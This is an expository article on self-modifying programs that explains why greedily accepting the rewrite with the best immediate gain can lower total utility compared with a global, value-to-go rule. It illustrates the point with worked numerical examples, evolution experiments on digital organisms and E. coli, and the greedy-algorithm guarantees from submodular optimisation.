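# Global and greedy self-modification: why a code change that helps now can be worse overall

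## What a self-modifying system chooses between

Self-modification is a change that a computer system makes to its own program. The program may include the code that searches for further changes, so one rewrite can affect which rewrites the system finds later and how fast it finds them. The system needs a rule for accepting or refusing rewrites. The greedy rule is to accept whatever helps most at the moment, while the global rule is to accept a rewrite only if it should lead to better results over the rest of the system's run than any alternative would.

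The contrast goes back to 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a hypothetical self-rewriting program in *Gödel Machines*. The program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber called its self-improvement strategy "not greedy" because the program must also show that its search would not find something better soon enough.

### How a program can rewrite itself

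Most computers keep a program's instructions in the same memory as its data, so a running program can overwrite its instructions as it would any other bits. Programmers of early machines used this to increase the memory address inside an instruction on each pass through a loop. In a simpler method that is now common, a program opens the file containing its own source code, edits it and starts the new version.

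To edit itself with any purpose, a program needs a description of itself. A complete description would seem to have to contain itself, and so on without end, but a program can avoid this regress by using one piece of text twice. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code without any input, consists of a stored text and a few instructions that print the text once as code and once as quoted data. The two printings together make up the whole program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find the same two-part design in the self-reproducing automata that John von Neumann studied in the late 1940s, where a working machine carries a tape with its own description. Both rest on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computation theory that guarantees self-describing programs exist in any general-purpose programming language.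 The three researchers then construct a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated computer, so it can examine its own behaviour and choose what to modify.

A system can modify itself without improving. A polymorphic virus, for example, alters its code from copy to copy but does not necessarily perform any better. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang adopt a scale by Roman Yampolskiy with three levels. The lowest is self-modification alone, the middle is better performance within a fixed framework, where returns diminish, and the highest is an improvement in the capacity to improve.

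In current AI systems, the "program" consists of a large trained model, whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, and scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model that handles things like prompts, tools and memory. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts durable changes to either part as self-improvement, as long as they come from signals produced by the agent's own activity, such as outcomes, critiques or proposed edits. Changes to the scaffolding are closest to the older idea of self-modification, because the agent edits its program directly.

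### Why the searcher may change too

Suppose engineers divide a system into one part that does tasks and a second part that improves the first. If the second part stays fixed, its design limits what the system can become. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that adding a third part to improve the second only moves the limit up one level, as would each further addition. They therefore put the first two parts into a single editable program, in which the improving part can rewrite itself.

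The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task part makes a single call to a language model. Its improving part receives the location of the program's files, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left in the experiment, and it can change any of the code in those files. In the main experiments, it could not change the procedure that selects which version to modify next, which the researchers set by hand.

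A learner's policy consists of its modifiable components. Schmidhuber calls the policy self-modifying if it includes the procedure that modifies it. In his machine, one component interacts with the world while another searches for rewrites, and the two share the computing time. One of the simplest rewrites he lists changes only how they divide that time. Giving the search more time leaves less for acting, so such a rewrite may well hurt performance at first. Any benefit comes through later rewrites, so a rule that ignores them won't count it.

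### Utility, horizon and value-to-go

To compare rewrites, a system needs a measure of how well things go. A utility function provides one by assigning a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Since the system rarely knows which course events will take, it uses expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible course of events by its probability and adding the results. For example, a rewrite that has equal chances of yielding 10 units of utility or none has an expected utility of 5.

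Designers can reward many different things. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that must keep finding petrol and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. Another is a machine that has a fixed time to find a short round trip through a large network. Its only reward comes at the deadline and equals 1 divided by the length of the shortest route it has found. Before the last step, a machine that looked only at the reward of the next step would have no basis for preferring one rewrite to another.

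Expected utility is a forecast, so a choice can be right by this measure even if it turns out to change nothing. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that runs an experiment to learn about its surroundings. Running the experiment may raise expected utility despite the resources it uses, even if the result then gives the machine no reason to change what it does.

The horizon is the length of time over which utility is still to be counted. It may be the rest of a machine's life or, as with the hyperagents, a fixed budget of rounds. Value-to-go is the expected total utility from now to the end of the system's life, given its present program and situation. Schmidhuber writes a typical version like this:

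$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{E_{\mu}(T \mid s, Env)} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $u(s, Env)$ is the value-to-go of a machine in state $s$ whose environment is in state $Env$. The state $s$ covers the contents of the machine's storage, its own program included.
- $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time step $\tau$. The large sigma adds up these rewards, starting from the present step, $time$.
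- $T$ is the machine's total lifetime. The machine may not know it in advance, so the sum runs up to the expected value of $T$.
- $E_{\mu}$ is an average over what might happen, weighted by the probabilities $\mu$ that the machine's assumptions about its environment supply.
- The vertical bar means "given".

Because $s$ contains the program, a rewrite changes $s$, and the formula gives a value for the machine with the rewrite and a value for the machine without it. A rewrite takes time from the machine's remaining life, so the same rewrite can be worth making early but not late, when too few steps remain to make up for the time spent. The upper limit of the sum can also change, since some actions prolong the machine's life. Schmidhuber also allows other utility functions, such as ones that favour the worst case over the average, or reward per unit of time over total reward.

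*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models self-modification as a choice the agent makes at every time step. The agent selects both an action in the world and the policy that will govern its next step, where a policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the next choice. Keeping the current policy is one of the options, so an agent that leaves its code alone is also making a choice. The usual calculation of value assumes a single policy from start to finish. For a self-modifying agent, the probability of each future action must instead come from the policy that will be in force at that time.

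A rewrite may also change the utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models such changes separately from changes of policy. Both rules below evaluate options using the utility function the system has when it chooses.

### The two rules

The greedy rule: accept the change with the largest immediate gain, ignoring its effect on later changes.

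The global rule: accept a change only if it gives a higher value-to-go than the alternatives, including waiting for a better change.

"Immediate gain" can mean extra reward over the next few steps or, in most practical systems, a higher score when the new version is tested now. The last clause of the global rule matters because a system that declines a rewrite keeps searching, so the value of declining includes what it may find later. A rewrite can therefore improve on the present program and still fail the global rule, because the search was likely to produce a much better one soon and the rewrite would have hindered it. If the system can make both changes, one after the other, with little loss, the global rule allows it to take the smaller one now.

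### Three things called "greedy"

The word fits several procedures, and they go wrong in different ways.

The simplest method is to rank versions by present score. The system tests each available version and continues from the one with the highest result, which is the greedy rule defined above. However, a high score doesn't guarantee good successors. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that, among recent agents, the best one now may not be the most capable of producing stronger descendants. How closely an agent's score matches its ability to improve itself depends on the task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code, because that is programming too, whereas an agent that gets better at writing poetry may not get any better at editing code.

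Looking one change ahead is more sophisticated and easier to mistake for the global rule. The system estimates rewards over the whole horizon, but as if the candidate rewrite were the last one it would ever make. Consider a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. Schmidhuber uses this as an example of a change whose value should be easy to prove, since the time it takes is negligible compared with a lifetime. A system that looks only one change ahead would reject it, however long its time horizon. It assumes there will be no more rewrites to find, so a faster search for them has no value, and installing the change still takes a little time.

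The remaining procedure accepts any change that passes a test on its own. Scores are noisy, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a paper on systems that optimise research software, mentions work that admits each modification only after a statistical check. As the paper says, such checks strengthen the evidence for a change. They reduce the number of useless or harmful edits that get through by luck. But they compare each edit only with the current version, not with other edits or with waiting. If two edits would each help alone but conflict when combined, the system keeps whichever arrived first, so the final program depends on the order of the candidates. Even a system that carefully estimated the long-run value of every edit could go wrong by accepting the first good one when a better one was close.

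### Greed and caution

A system's caution is how much evidence it demands before it accepts a change, which is separate from whether it follows the global or the greedy rule. A greedy system can be extremely cautious, insisting on near certainty that an edit raises its current score, without ever considering how the edit affects later scores.

The global rule can also favour an immediate change. Schmidhuber gives the case of an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, when the shops close at half past. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket. Unless its policy already includes an evening trip for food, it should make a small, simple rewrite at once so that it goes. A global chooser accepts this change because waiting for a better plan would mean going hungry tonight. The change also leaves most later decisions open, since the agent can work out the details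 of the route on the way and decide tomorrow's behaviour tomorrow. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites of this kind to be easier to justify by proof than total ones.

The same rule can favour a long period of lower reward. In another of his examples, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years has a hard problem to solve. Its expected total reward may be highest if it spends the first 10 years building faster hardware for itself. During those years it could get more reward by working on the problem with its existing hardware, and a system that ranked its options by the coming year's reward would do that.

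## How a change that helps now can lower total utility

Suppose a program gains 1 unit of utility per period. Change A is available at the start and raises this to 3 per period. Change B raises it to 6, but the program's search will find B only after two periods. The greedy rule accepts A, because 3 is more than 1 and B is not yet available.

Accepting A may be the right choice. If A leaves the search intact and B still works with A in place, the program earns 3 per period for two periods and then 6 per period for eight, a total of 54. Declining A and waiting for B yields 50.

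Accepting A is a mistake when A damages something B depends on. A may delete the search, slow it down, or alter a part of the program that B needs. A greedy program can also miss a better version of itself when reaching that version takes several changes that are each harmful alone.

### A change that deletes the search

Suppose A works by deleting the search and giving its computing time to the task. The program then earns 3 in every period and never gets B. Over ten periods it earns 30, but it would have earned 50 by waiting. Over three periods, however, it earns 9 with A and would have earned 8 by waiting.

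| Periods left | Accept A | Wait for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 | 300 | 590 |

Over H periods, A yields 3H. Waiting yields a total of 2 over the first two periods and 6 in each later period, or 6H − 10. These are equal at H = 10/3, so a program with three periods left should take A and a program with four or more should wait. From four periods on, each extra period adds 3 to the loss from taking A, because taking A permanently rules out B.

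A system that looks only one change ahead makes the same mistake as a greedy one, because it compares the 30 units from A with the 10 units from staying unchanged. Lengthening its horizon only makes A look better.

Deleting the search for rewrites is sometimes correct even for a machine with a long lifetime. Schmidhuber describes environments where repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. His machine may then delete most of its slower software, including the search, because no useful rewrites remain to be found. In many other cases, he expects the machine to keep searching and only speed up parts of the search.

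*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources in a simulated world. Mutation is similar to a search because it is how the programs find improvements, and the mutation rate measures how hard they search. In this experiment, the search could disappear. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so searching has an immediate disadvantage.

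The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates. A rate of about 4.6 mutations per program per generation gave the highest final fitness, a measure of success in reproducing, but the lowest rate did best in the first 50 generations. The researchers then had programs with the best long-run rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs could not improve any further, but they drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 contests.

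When the mutation rate could evolve, it settled far below the best rate. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness averaged 4.61 in populations that started with a high rate and 1.23 in those that started with a low one. Populations held at the best rate reached 14.45.

The comparison with self-modification is imperfect because the loss came from competition. Programs that mutated less immediately left more copies and crowded out the rest before the benefits of searching could appear. A single program that edits itself may have no such rivals. If it can estimate the value of searching, the experiment does not imply that it must stop.

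### A change that slows the search

Now suppose A keeps the search but slows it, so that B arrives after period 6. The program earns 3 units per period for six periods and 6 per period for four, a total of 42. This is more than the 30 units it would earn with no search, but 8 less than it would earn by declining A.

A small delay would be worth accepting. If A delays B until after period d, the ten-period total is 3d + 6(10 − d), or 60 − 3d, which exceeds 50 as long as d is below 10/3. Receiving B one period late therefore still raises the total, to 51, but receiving it two periods late lowers the total to 48. A delay until after period 6 lowers the total by 8 units whether the program runs for ten periods or a hundred, because the program earns 6 per period once B has arrived, with or without A. The loss keeps growing only if A also delays the changes that come after B.

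Programmers face a similar choice when they write code quickly and leave it hard to maintain. They call the result technical debt, which *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) describes as a trade-off between fast development now and easy maintenance later.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, measured this trade-off in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They compared 806 projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Their code stayed 41.6% more complex on average, and warnings from automatic code checkers stayed 30.3% higher. In the researchers' statistical models, an increase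 in either complexity or warnings led to fewer lines added later.

Technical debt probably explains only part of the fading gain. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel the whole benefit of Cursor, far more than they observed. They think it highly plausible that many developers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which suggests they were still using it, the projects kept some extra speed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports a related pattern for more autonomous coding agents. Projects gained lasting speed only if the agent was their first visible AI tool, but complexity and warnings rose either way.

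In these projects, people chose the tool, and they could drop it or set aside time to clean up the code. A self-modifying agent could do the same only if its procedure for choosing changes assigned some value to a clean-up that doesn't raise its present score. The agent's tangled code may also include the code that does the editing, a problem the developers did not have.

### A change that blocks a better one

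A change can make a later improvement unusable without slowing the search that finds it. Suppose A stores the program's data in a new format and B works only with the old one. The search still finds B after two periods, but the program cannot use it. If the search finds nothing else, the program's total utility over ten periods is 30, the same as if it had deleted the search.

How much this matters depends on how much utility the program loses by replacing A. Suppose it can remove A and install B for a one-off loss of c units. It then gains 6 units in total over the first two periods, loses c, and gains 48 over the other eight, for a total of 54 − c. Taking A first is better than waiting if c is below 4, which is the extra utility A adds in the two periods before B arrives. If c is 10, the program should have waited. But if it has already taken A, it should still switch when B arrives, because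 it ends with 44 units instead of 30.

Biologists have traced a case like this to single mutations. In an experiment by Richard Lenski, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have been evolving in the laboratory for tens of thousands of generations. The researchers freeze samples along the way and can revive them later. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four strains from generation 500 of one population. Descendants of two of them had later taken over the population, while the other two lines had died out. Yet at generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers.

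To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each strain and let them evolve for 883 generations. By the end, the winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average than the losers' descendants, so the winning strains had more room to improve.

At least part of the reason was a gene called *topA*, which affects how the cell's DNA coils. Winners and losers carried different mutations in this gene, both beneficial when they appeared. The next large gain came from a mutation in another gene, *spoT*, which raises fitness by about 9% in the original strain. It gave much the same benefit alongside the winners' version of *topA*, but little or none alongside the losers' version. In the repeated runs, *spoT* mutations appeared in 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. Most of the winners'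 descendants overtook the losers without a *spoT* mutation, so Woods and colleagues conclude that other interactions between genes probably contributed too.

The greedy rule would have selected the eventual losers at generation 500. The bacteria avoided this because a population can hold many versions at once, and the weaker strain survived long enough to catch up. But at a constant disadvantage of 6.3%, it would have died out in about 350 more generations. A program that overwrites itself keeps only one version, so it can't return to its earlier code unless it saves a copy, as some coding agents do.

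### Changes that help only together

Every change in the cases above improved the original program, but sometimes a program has to get worse before it can get better. Suppose a different program earns 10 per period and has three possible changes. Either C or D alone lowers earnings to 9, but the two together raise them to 15. The third change, E, raises earnings to 12 and makes C and D impossible.

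The greedy rule takes E and stops. Without E, it would have stopped earlier, at 10, because neither C nor D is an improvement by itself. A program in this position is at a local optimum, meaning that no single available change improves it, although some combination would.

If the program can install one change per period, it can install C in the first period and D in the second. It then earns 9 in the first period and 15 in each of the other nine, or 144 over ten periods, compared with 120 from E. Both options total 24 after two periods, and the total from C and D is higher from the third period on.

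The program might not know that D exists when it installs C. Suppose it finds D after the first period with probability p. If it must keep C either way, the expected total over ten periods is 90 + 54p, and trying C is better than installing E at the start only when p is above about 0.56. If it can replace C with E when it doesn't find D, the worst total is 117, which is 3 less than E would give from the start. Trying C is then better whenever p is above 1/9.

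One way to avoid this problem is to test every combination of changes in advance, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred candidate changes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing them all may reduce utility by more than the best combination would ever add, which is the main practical argument for testing changes one at a time.

Biologists call a stretch of harmful intermediate steps a fitness valley. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested how much crossing such valleys matters, again with self-replicating programs. In some populations, they replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. Those populations ended up less fit than ordinary ones, where harmful mutations were allowed.

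Harmful mutations were still very rarely useful. Covert's own account of the work describes 50 populations that each evolved for 45,000 generations. The lines leading to the most successful programs contained only 36 harmful mutations that set up a large recovery, and 11 of these were necessary for the populations to continue evolving as they did. He adds that no one could have predicted which harmful mutations would be useful. A system that freely accepted harmful changes would therefore mostly damage itself.

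Unlike evolution, a self-modifying program can skip the harmful intermediate step, though it still has to find the right pair of changes. An organism with a harmful mutation has to live with it until the second mutation arrives. A program can install C and D together in a test copy, see that the pair has a utility of 15, and switch over without ever running at 9.

Wide valleys also make it harder to maintain a good search. In a simpler simulated world, Clune and colleagues varied the width of the valley between a low peak and a higher one. With a narrow valley or none, mutation rates evolved close to their best values. As the valley widened, the programs needed more mutations to cross it, so the best rate rose, but the rate that evolved fell.

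The researchers attribute this to the time a program spends searching before it finds anything useful. In one set of 250 contests, programs with the best rate competed against programs with a quarter of that rate and took over the population 149 times. When one of the programs with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, and so already had the improvement, they took over 242 times.

The greedy rule can miss even a first step that helps a little, if another change helps more. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, studied such a case in one of Lenski's populations. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose in a liquid that also contains about twelve times as much citrate, which the original strain cannot use as food. Using citrate fully takes at least two mutations. The researchers inserted the first one into the original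 strain and found a benefit of about 1%, close to the limit of what they could measure.

Early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose brought larger gains and would have outcompeted this one. By about 10,000 generations, other mutations had accumulated in the lineage, and with them the same first step lowered fitness by 5.4%. Later mutations reversed this, and by 29,000 generations the step raised fitness by 2.4%. The bacteria began to use citrate after about 31,500 generations, or roughly 15 years. In other laboratories, *E. coli* left to starve with citrate as the only available food evolved full citrate use within eight weeks.

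### Waiting for a change that never comes

The comparison so far has assumed that B is certain to arrive. Suppose instead that the search finds B after two periods with probability q and otherwise never finds it. A program that permanently declines A earns at least 1 unit in each of the ten periods, plus 5 more in each of the last eight if B arrives. Its expected total is 10 + 40q, which beats the 30 units from A only when q is above 0.5. If the search never finds B, the program ends with 10 units, a third of what it would have earned with A.

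If A is still available after the two periods, the program can wait, check whether B has arrived, and take A if it has not. The expected total is then 26 + 24q, so waiting is worthwhile whenever q is above 1/6. Much of the risk in waiting comes from the possibility of losing the alternative in the meantime.

Often the search has no set date by which it will have succeeded or failed. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of finding B in each period, and A remains available throughout. By waiting one more period, the program loses 2 units, because it gets 1 instead of 3, but has a one in ten chance of gaining an extra 3 units in every later period. With eight periods left, the expected gain is 2.1 units, so the program should wait. With seven left, the expected gain is 1.8 units, so it should take A.

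When the program starts with ten periods, the best plan is therefore to wait up to three periods for B and then give up. This plan has an expected total of 31.1 units, slightly more than the 30 a greedy program gets by taking A at once. A program that waits for B without a deadline does worse than the greedy one, with an expected total of only 27.4.

Each unsuccessful period should also lower the program's estimate of its chances. If the program starts with a 50% chance that B exists, and has a 30% chance per period of finding B if it does, then after three unsuccessful periods the chance that B exists has fallen to about 25%. A program that keeps using its original estimate will wait too long. Leon and colleagues note that the other eleven *E. coli* populations still could not use citrate after more than 60,000 generations, nearly twice as long as the successful population had needed. They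 think these populations may still evolve the ability, but they cannot say when.

Preparing can lose reward just as waiting does. Schmidhuber discusses a general problem-solving method by Marcus Hutter that looks for good programs to run by checking every possible proof up to a chosen length, and does nothing useful until it finishes. Each small increase in that length roughly doubles the time required. In an environment that rewards every press of a lever, a machine loses reward throughout this preparation, and a short proof can show that it should stop preparing and press the lever.

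Schmidhuber's machine can wait too long because it needs a proof before every rewrite. He acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, it can never find one. It then keeps its original program for its whole lifetime, even if a rewrite it could not prove useful would have produced far more utility.

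## When the best immediate change is also the best overall

A program can lose utility by taking a change too early or by waiting too long for a better one. Measuring either loss requires a standard for the best result the program could have achieved. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define such a standard by comparing whole programs at launch.

### The best program to launch

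In their model, the environment includes the computer that runs the program. The environment therefore carries out every step of the program's computation, and it can alter or destroy the program's code and memory. The programmers control only the starting program, which can have at most $l$ bits. The best one is the program whose launch leads to the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

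$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\left[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\right]$$

- $\pi_1$ is the program at launch, and $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of all programs of at most $l$ bits. $\pi_t$ is whatever the environment has turned the program into by step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the history up to then.
- $\rho$ is the probability of each possible next state of the program, given its history.
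- $u$ is the utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1. $\gamma$ is the weight of each step, and the weights add up to 1, which keeps the total finite.
- $V$ is the expected weighted utility still to come, or value-to-go.

The limit on length applies only at launch, so the program may grow afterwards.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The program is a small square of these cells. Utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives, and 0 once it is gone. Other patterns can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best program is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn to dodge these patterns.

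This definition does not require or forbid any particular rule for accepting changes. The time a program spends deciding counts against it like any other use of time. If a short greedy program earns more on average than any other program of at most $l$ bits, it is the best one to launch.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), had already argued for judging programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected utility across the environments it may face. Their example is a personal computer playing tournament chess. A program that searched every game to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time, so no program on that machine can play perfectly within the time limit. But the machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected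 utility. Their definition assumes a fixed machine and an environment that cannot change the code, whereas Orseau and Ring's environment can. Russell and Subramanian did not work out the case of programs that learn, but they expected that a learning program too small to settle on one lasting configuration would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

### Choosing one change at a time

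A program that is already running has to choose its next change. Orseau and Ring also give a version of their formula in which the program outputs two things at each step, an action and the program that will run next. Its value is the utility of the present step plus the value of its successor. If the program always picks the best successor available, the result is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

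$$V_n(x) = \max_{c \in C(x)} \left( r(x,c) + E\left[V_{n-1}(x') \mid x, c\right] \right), \qquad V_0 = 0$$

Here $n$ is the number of periods left. The state $x$ covers the program and everything else that affects its future, such as the changes its search has already found. The set $C(x)$ contains the changes the program can make now, including no change. $r(x,c)$ is the utility the program gets this period if it makes change $c$, and $x'$ is the state afterwards.

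A program that follows this equation looks only at its next change, yet no plan that looks further ahead can do better. With one period left, only that period's utility remains, so the change with the largest $r$ is best. Suppose that $V_{n-1}$ is the best possible expected total for $n-1$ periods. Any plan for $n$ periods starts with some change $c$ and can earn no more than $V_{n-1}$ after that. The maximum in the equation is therefore the most that any plan can earn, and a program earns it by picking the top-ranked change every time.

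Change A deletes the search. With ten periods left, it yields 3 now and 27 later, while waiting yields 1 now and 49 later. The greedy rule picks A because it counts only the immediate yield. The Bellman equation favors waiting, since its total is 50 and A's is 30. In the example with C, D and E, installing C yields 9 now and 135 later, a total of 144, compared with 139 for doing nothing for one period and 120 for installing E. A program that ranks single changes by total value therefore accepts C even though C lowers its present earnings, because the 135 already includes the later benefit of D.

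The greedy rule fails in these cases because it ranks changes by $r$ and leaves out the rest of the sum. Choosing one change at a time is not itself a problem. A system that looks only one change ahead includes the second term but miscalculates it by leaving out later changes.

The estimates need not be exact, since only their ranking affects the choice. For A, the two options are 20 units apart, so a program still chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than 10 units. A program usually can't get exact values. Orseau and Ring say that their definition of the best self-modifying program with limited time and memory is uncomputable, although the program that satisfies it would be computable.

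### When immediate gain gives the right ranking

Sometimes $r$ alone ranks the changes correctly, and the greedy rule is harmless. This is so under three conditions:

- **Independent gains:** each change adds the same amount per period, whatever other changes the program has.
- **Unaffected search:** adopting a change does not alter which later changes the search finds, or when it finds them.
- **Free undoing:** the program can remove a change at any time without losing utility.

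Suppose a program earns 10 per period and can install one change per period. Three changes are available, which add 4, 2 and 1 per period regardless of which others are installed. Over ten periods, the program earns 166 if it installs the largest first and 160 if it installs the smallest first. It ends up with the same three changes either way, so the order affects only when each gain starts. Installing a smaller change before a larger one loses the difference between their gains for every period the larger one is delayed.

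The example also assumes that a change's benefit stays the same over time. This is false for Schmidhuber's machine that spends ten years building faster hardware, because its benefit comes only after a long loss.

If the gains from changes are independent and the changes don't affect the search, the program never has a reason to remove a beneficial change. The ability to undo any change without penalty becomes useful when two changes conflict. The table shows how much it helps in the earlier examples, with totals over ten periods for a program that has this ability.

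| Example | Condition that fails | Greedy total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletes the search | Unaffected search | 30 | 50 |
| A slows the search, so B arrives after period 6 | Unaffected search | 42 | 50 |
| A stores data in a format B cannot use | Independent gains | 54 | 54 |
| C and D help only together, and E rules them out | Independent gains | 120 | 144 |

Letting the greedy program undo changes without penalty removes the loss only when A and B need different data formats. In that case, the program takes A and drops it when B arrives. In the other cases, it could undo its mistake but never does, because removing A or E would lower its present earnings.

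The biological cases fail in the same two ways. Mutations that lower the mutation rate affect the search itself, and the gains from the *topA* and *spoT* mutations in *E. coli* were not independent.

### Diminishing returns

Useful changes often overlap. Two changes that speed up the same subroutine may be worth less together than the sum of their separate gains. The greedy rule can then make mistakes, but under certain assumptions their size is limited.

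Let $f(S)$ be the score of a program with the set of changes $S$. Mathematicians call $f$ submodular if gains never grow as the set does. For every set $S$, every set $T$ that contains it and every change $x$ outside $T$:

$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\geq\; f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T)$$

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a lower bound on how well the greedy rule does when choosing a fixed number of such changes. If the program has room for $k$ changes and the rule picks them one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, the total improvement is at least $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$ of what the best possible set would give. This fraction is 75% for two changes and about 65% for ten, and it never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

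The proof, given in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026), is short. Suppose the program's score is $d$ below the score of the best set. Adding all $k$ changes in the best set would close this gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each change separately now would total at least $d$, so at least one change would gain $d/k$ or more. The greedy rule picks the change with the largest gain, so every pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ picks, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

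For example, suppose a program fails six tests and has room for two changes. One change fixes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, another fixes tests 1, 2 and 3, and a third fixes tests 4, 5 and 6. The greedy rule selects the first change, which fixes four tests, and then either of the others fixes only one more. This fixes five tests in total, while the second and third changes together would fix all six. Five is 83% of the best result, above the guaranteed 75%.

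The guarantee is stronger when changes overlap less. Dutta and colleagues describe a measure of overlap called curvature, which compares what a change adds on its own with what it adds after all the others. If every change still adds at least half as much when it comes last, the greedy rule achieves at least 79% of the best possible improvement. If every change adds its full amount even when it comes last, the greedy result is the best possible.

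According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the number of items can guarantee a larger fraction than $1 - 1/e$ in general, unless P equals NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP. If it did, many problems that now seem intractable could be solved quickly.

More computation raises the guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed a method that tries every starting set of a given size and fills the remaining places greedily. By their formula, a program choosing ten changes raises its guarantee from 65% to 69% if it tries each change as a start, and to about 73% if it tries each pair. With a hundred candidates, each of these steps multiplies the computation by roughly a hundred.

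### What the guarantee assumes

Besides diminishing returns, the theorem assumes that adding a change never lowers the score and that every candidate is available from the start. It also applies only to the final set of changes, so it ignores utility that the program gains or loses along the way. The theorem doesn't cover a change that deletes the search, because that change alters which candidates the program will ever have.

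Every change must also take up the same amount of room. Suppose a program has 100 kilobytes of free memory. One change uses all of it and adds 2 units, while each of a hundred others uses 1 kilobyte and adds 1 unit. The greedy rule takes the large change and gains 2 units when it could have gained 100. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) confirms that there is no limit to how far the plain greedy rule can fall short when changes take up different amounts of room, and analyses modified versions that do have such a limit.

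A milder restriction limits the number of changes in each part of the program, such as one per module. Dutta and colleagues report that the greedy rule then achieves at least half of the best possible improvement. It achieves only half if, for example, one module has two equally good changes and the greedy rule picks the one that duplicates the only change available for another module.

Changes that help only together break the premise of diminishing returns. C lowers earnings by 1 on its own but raises them by 6 once D is in place, so its gain grows as other changes are added. It also breaks the premise that adding a change never lowers the score. The greedy rule could do badly even if no change did harm. Suppose two changes add nothing separately but 5 units together, while many others add 0.1 each and their gains add up. If the program has room for two changes, the greedy rule picks two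 of the small ones and gains 0.2, which is 4% of the best result. Making the small changes smaller would bring that fraction as close to zero as one likes.

Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, find such complementary items in the choice of training data for machine learning. Two nearby examples on opposite sides of the boundary between two categories locate it much better than either would alone. Bai and Bilmes also prove that if we assume only that extra items never lower the score, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. Replacing the greedy rule with another fast algorithm therefore does not solve the general problem.

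Their positive result covers cases where items reinforce each other only a little. Suppose there are no overlaps, and each item adds on its own at least 80% of what it adds when all the others are present. Then the greedy rule reaches at least 80% of the best result. The theorem gives no guarantee for C and D, because neither adds anything on its own.

A self-modifying program can also observe the effect of one change before choosing the next. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the greedy rule's 63% guarantee to choices of this kind, provided the expected gain from each remaining item never rises as observations come in. One of the paper's examples is placing sensors one at a time, where each sensor may turn out to be faulty.

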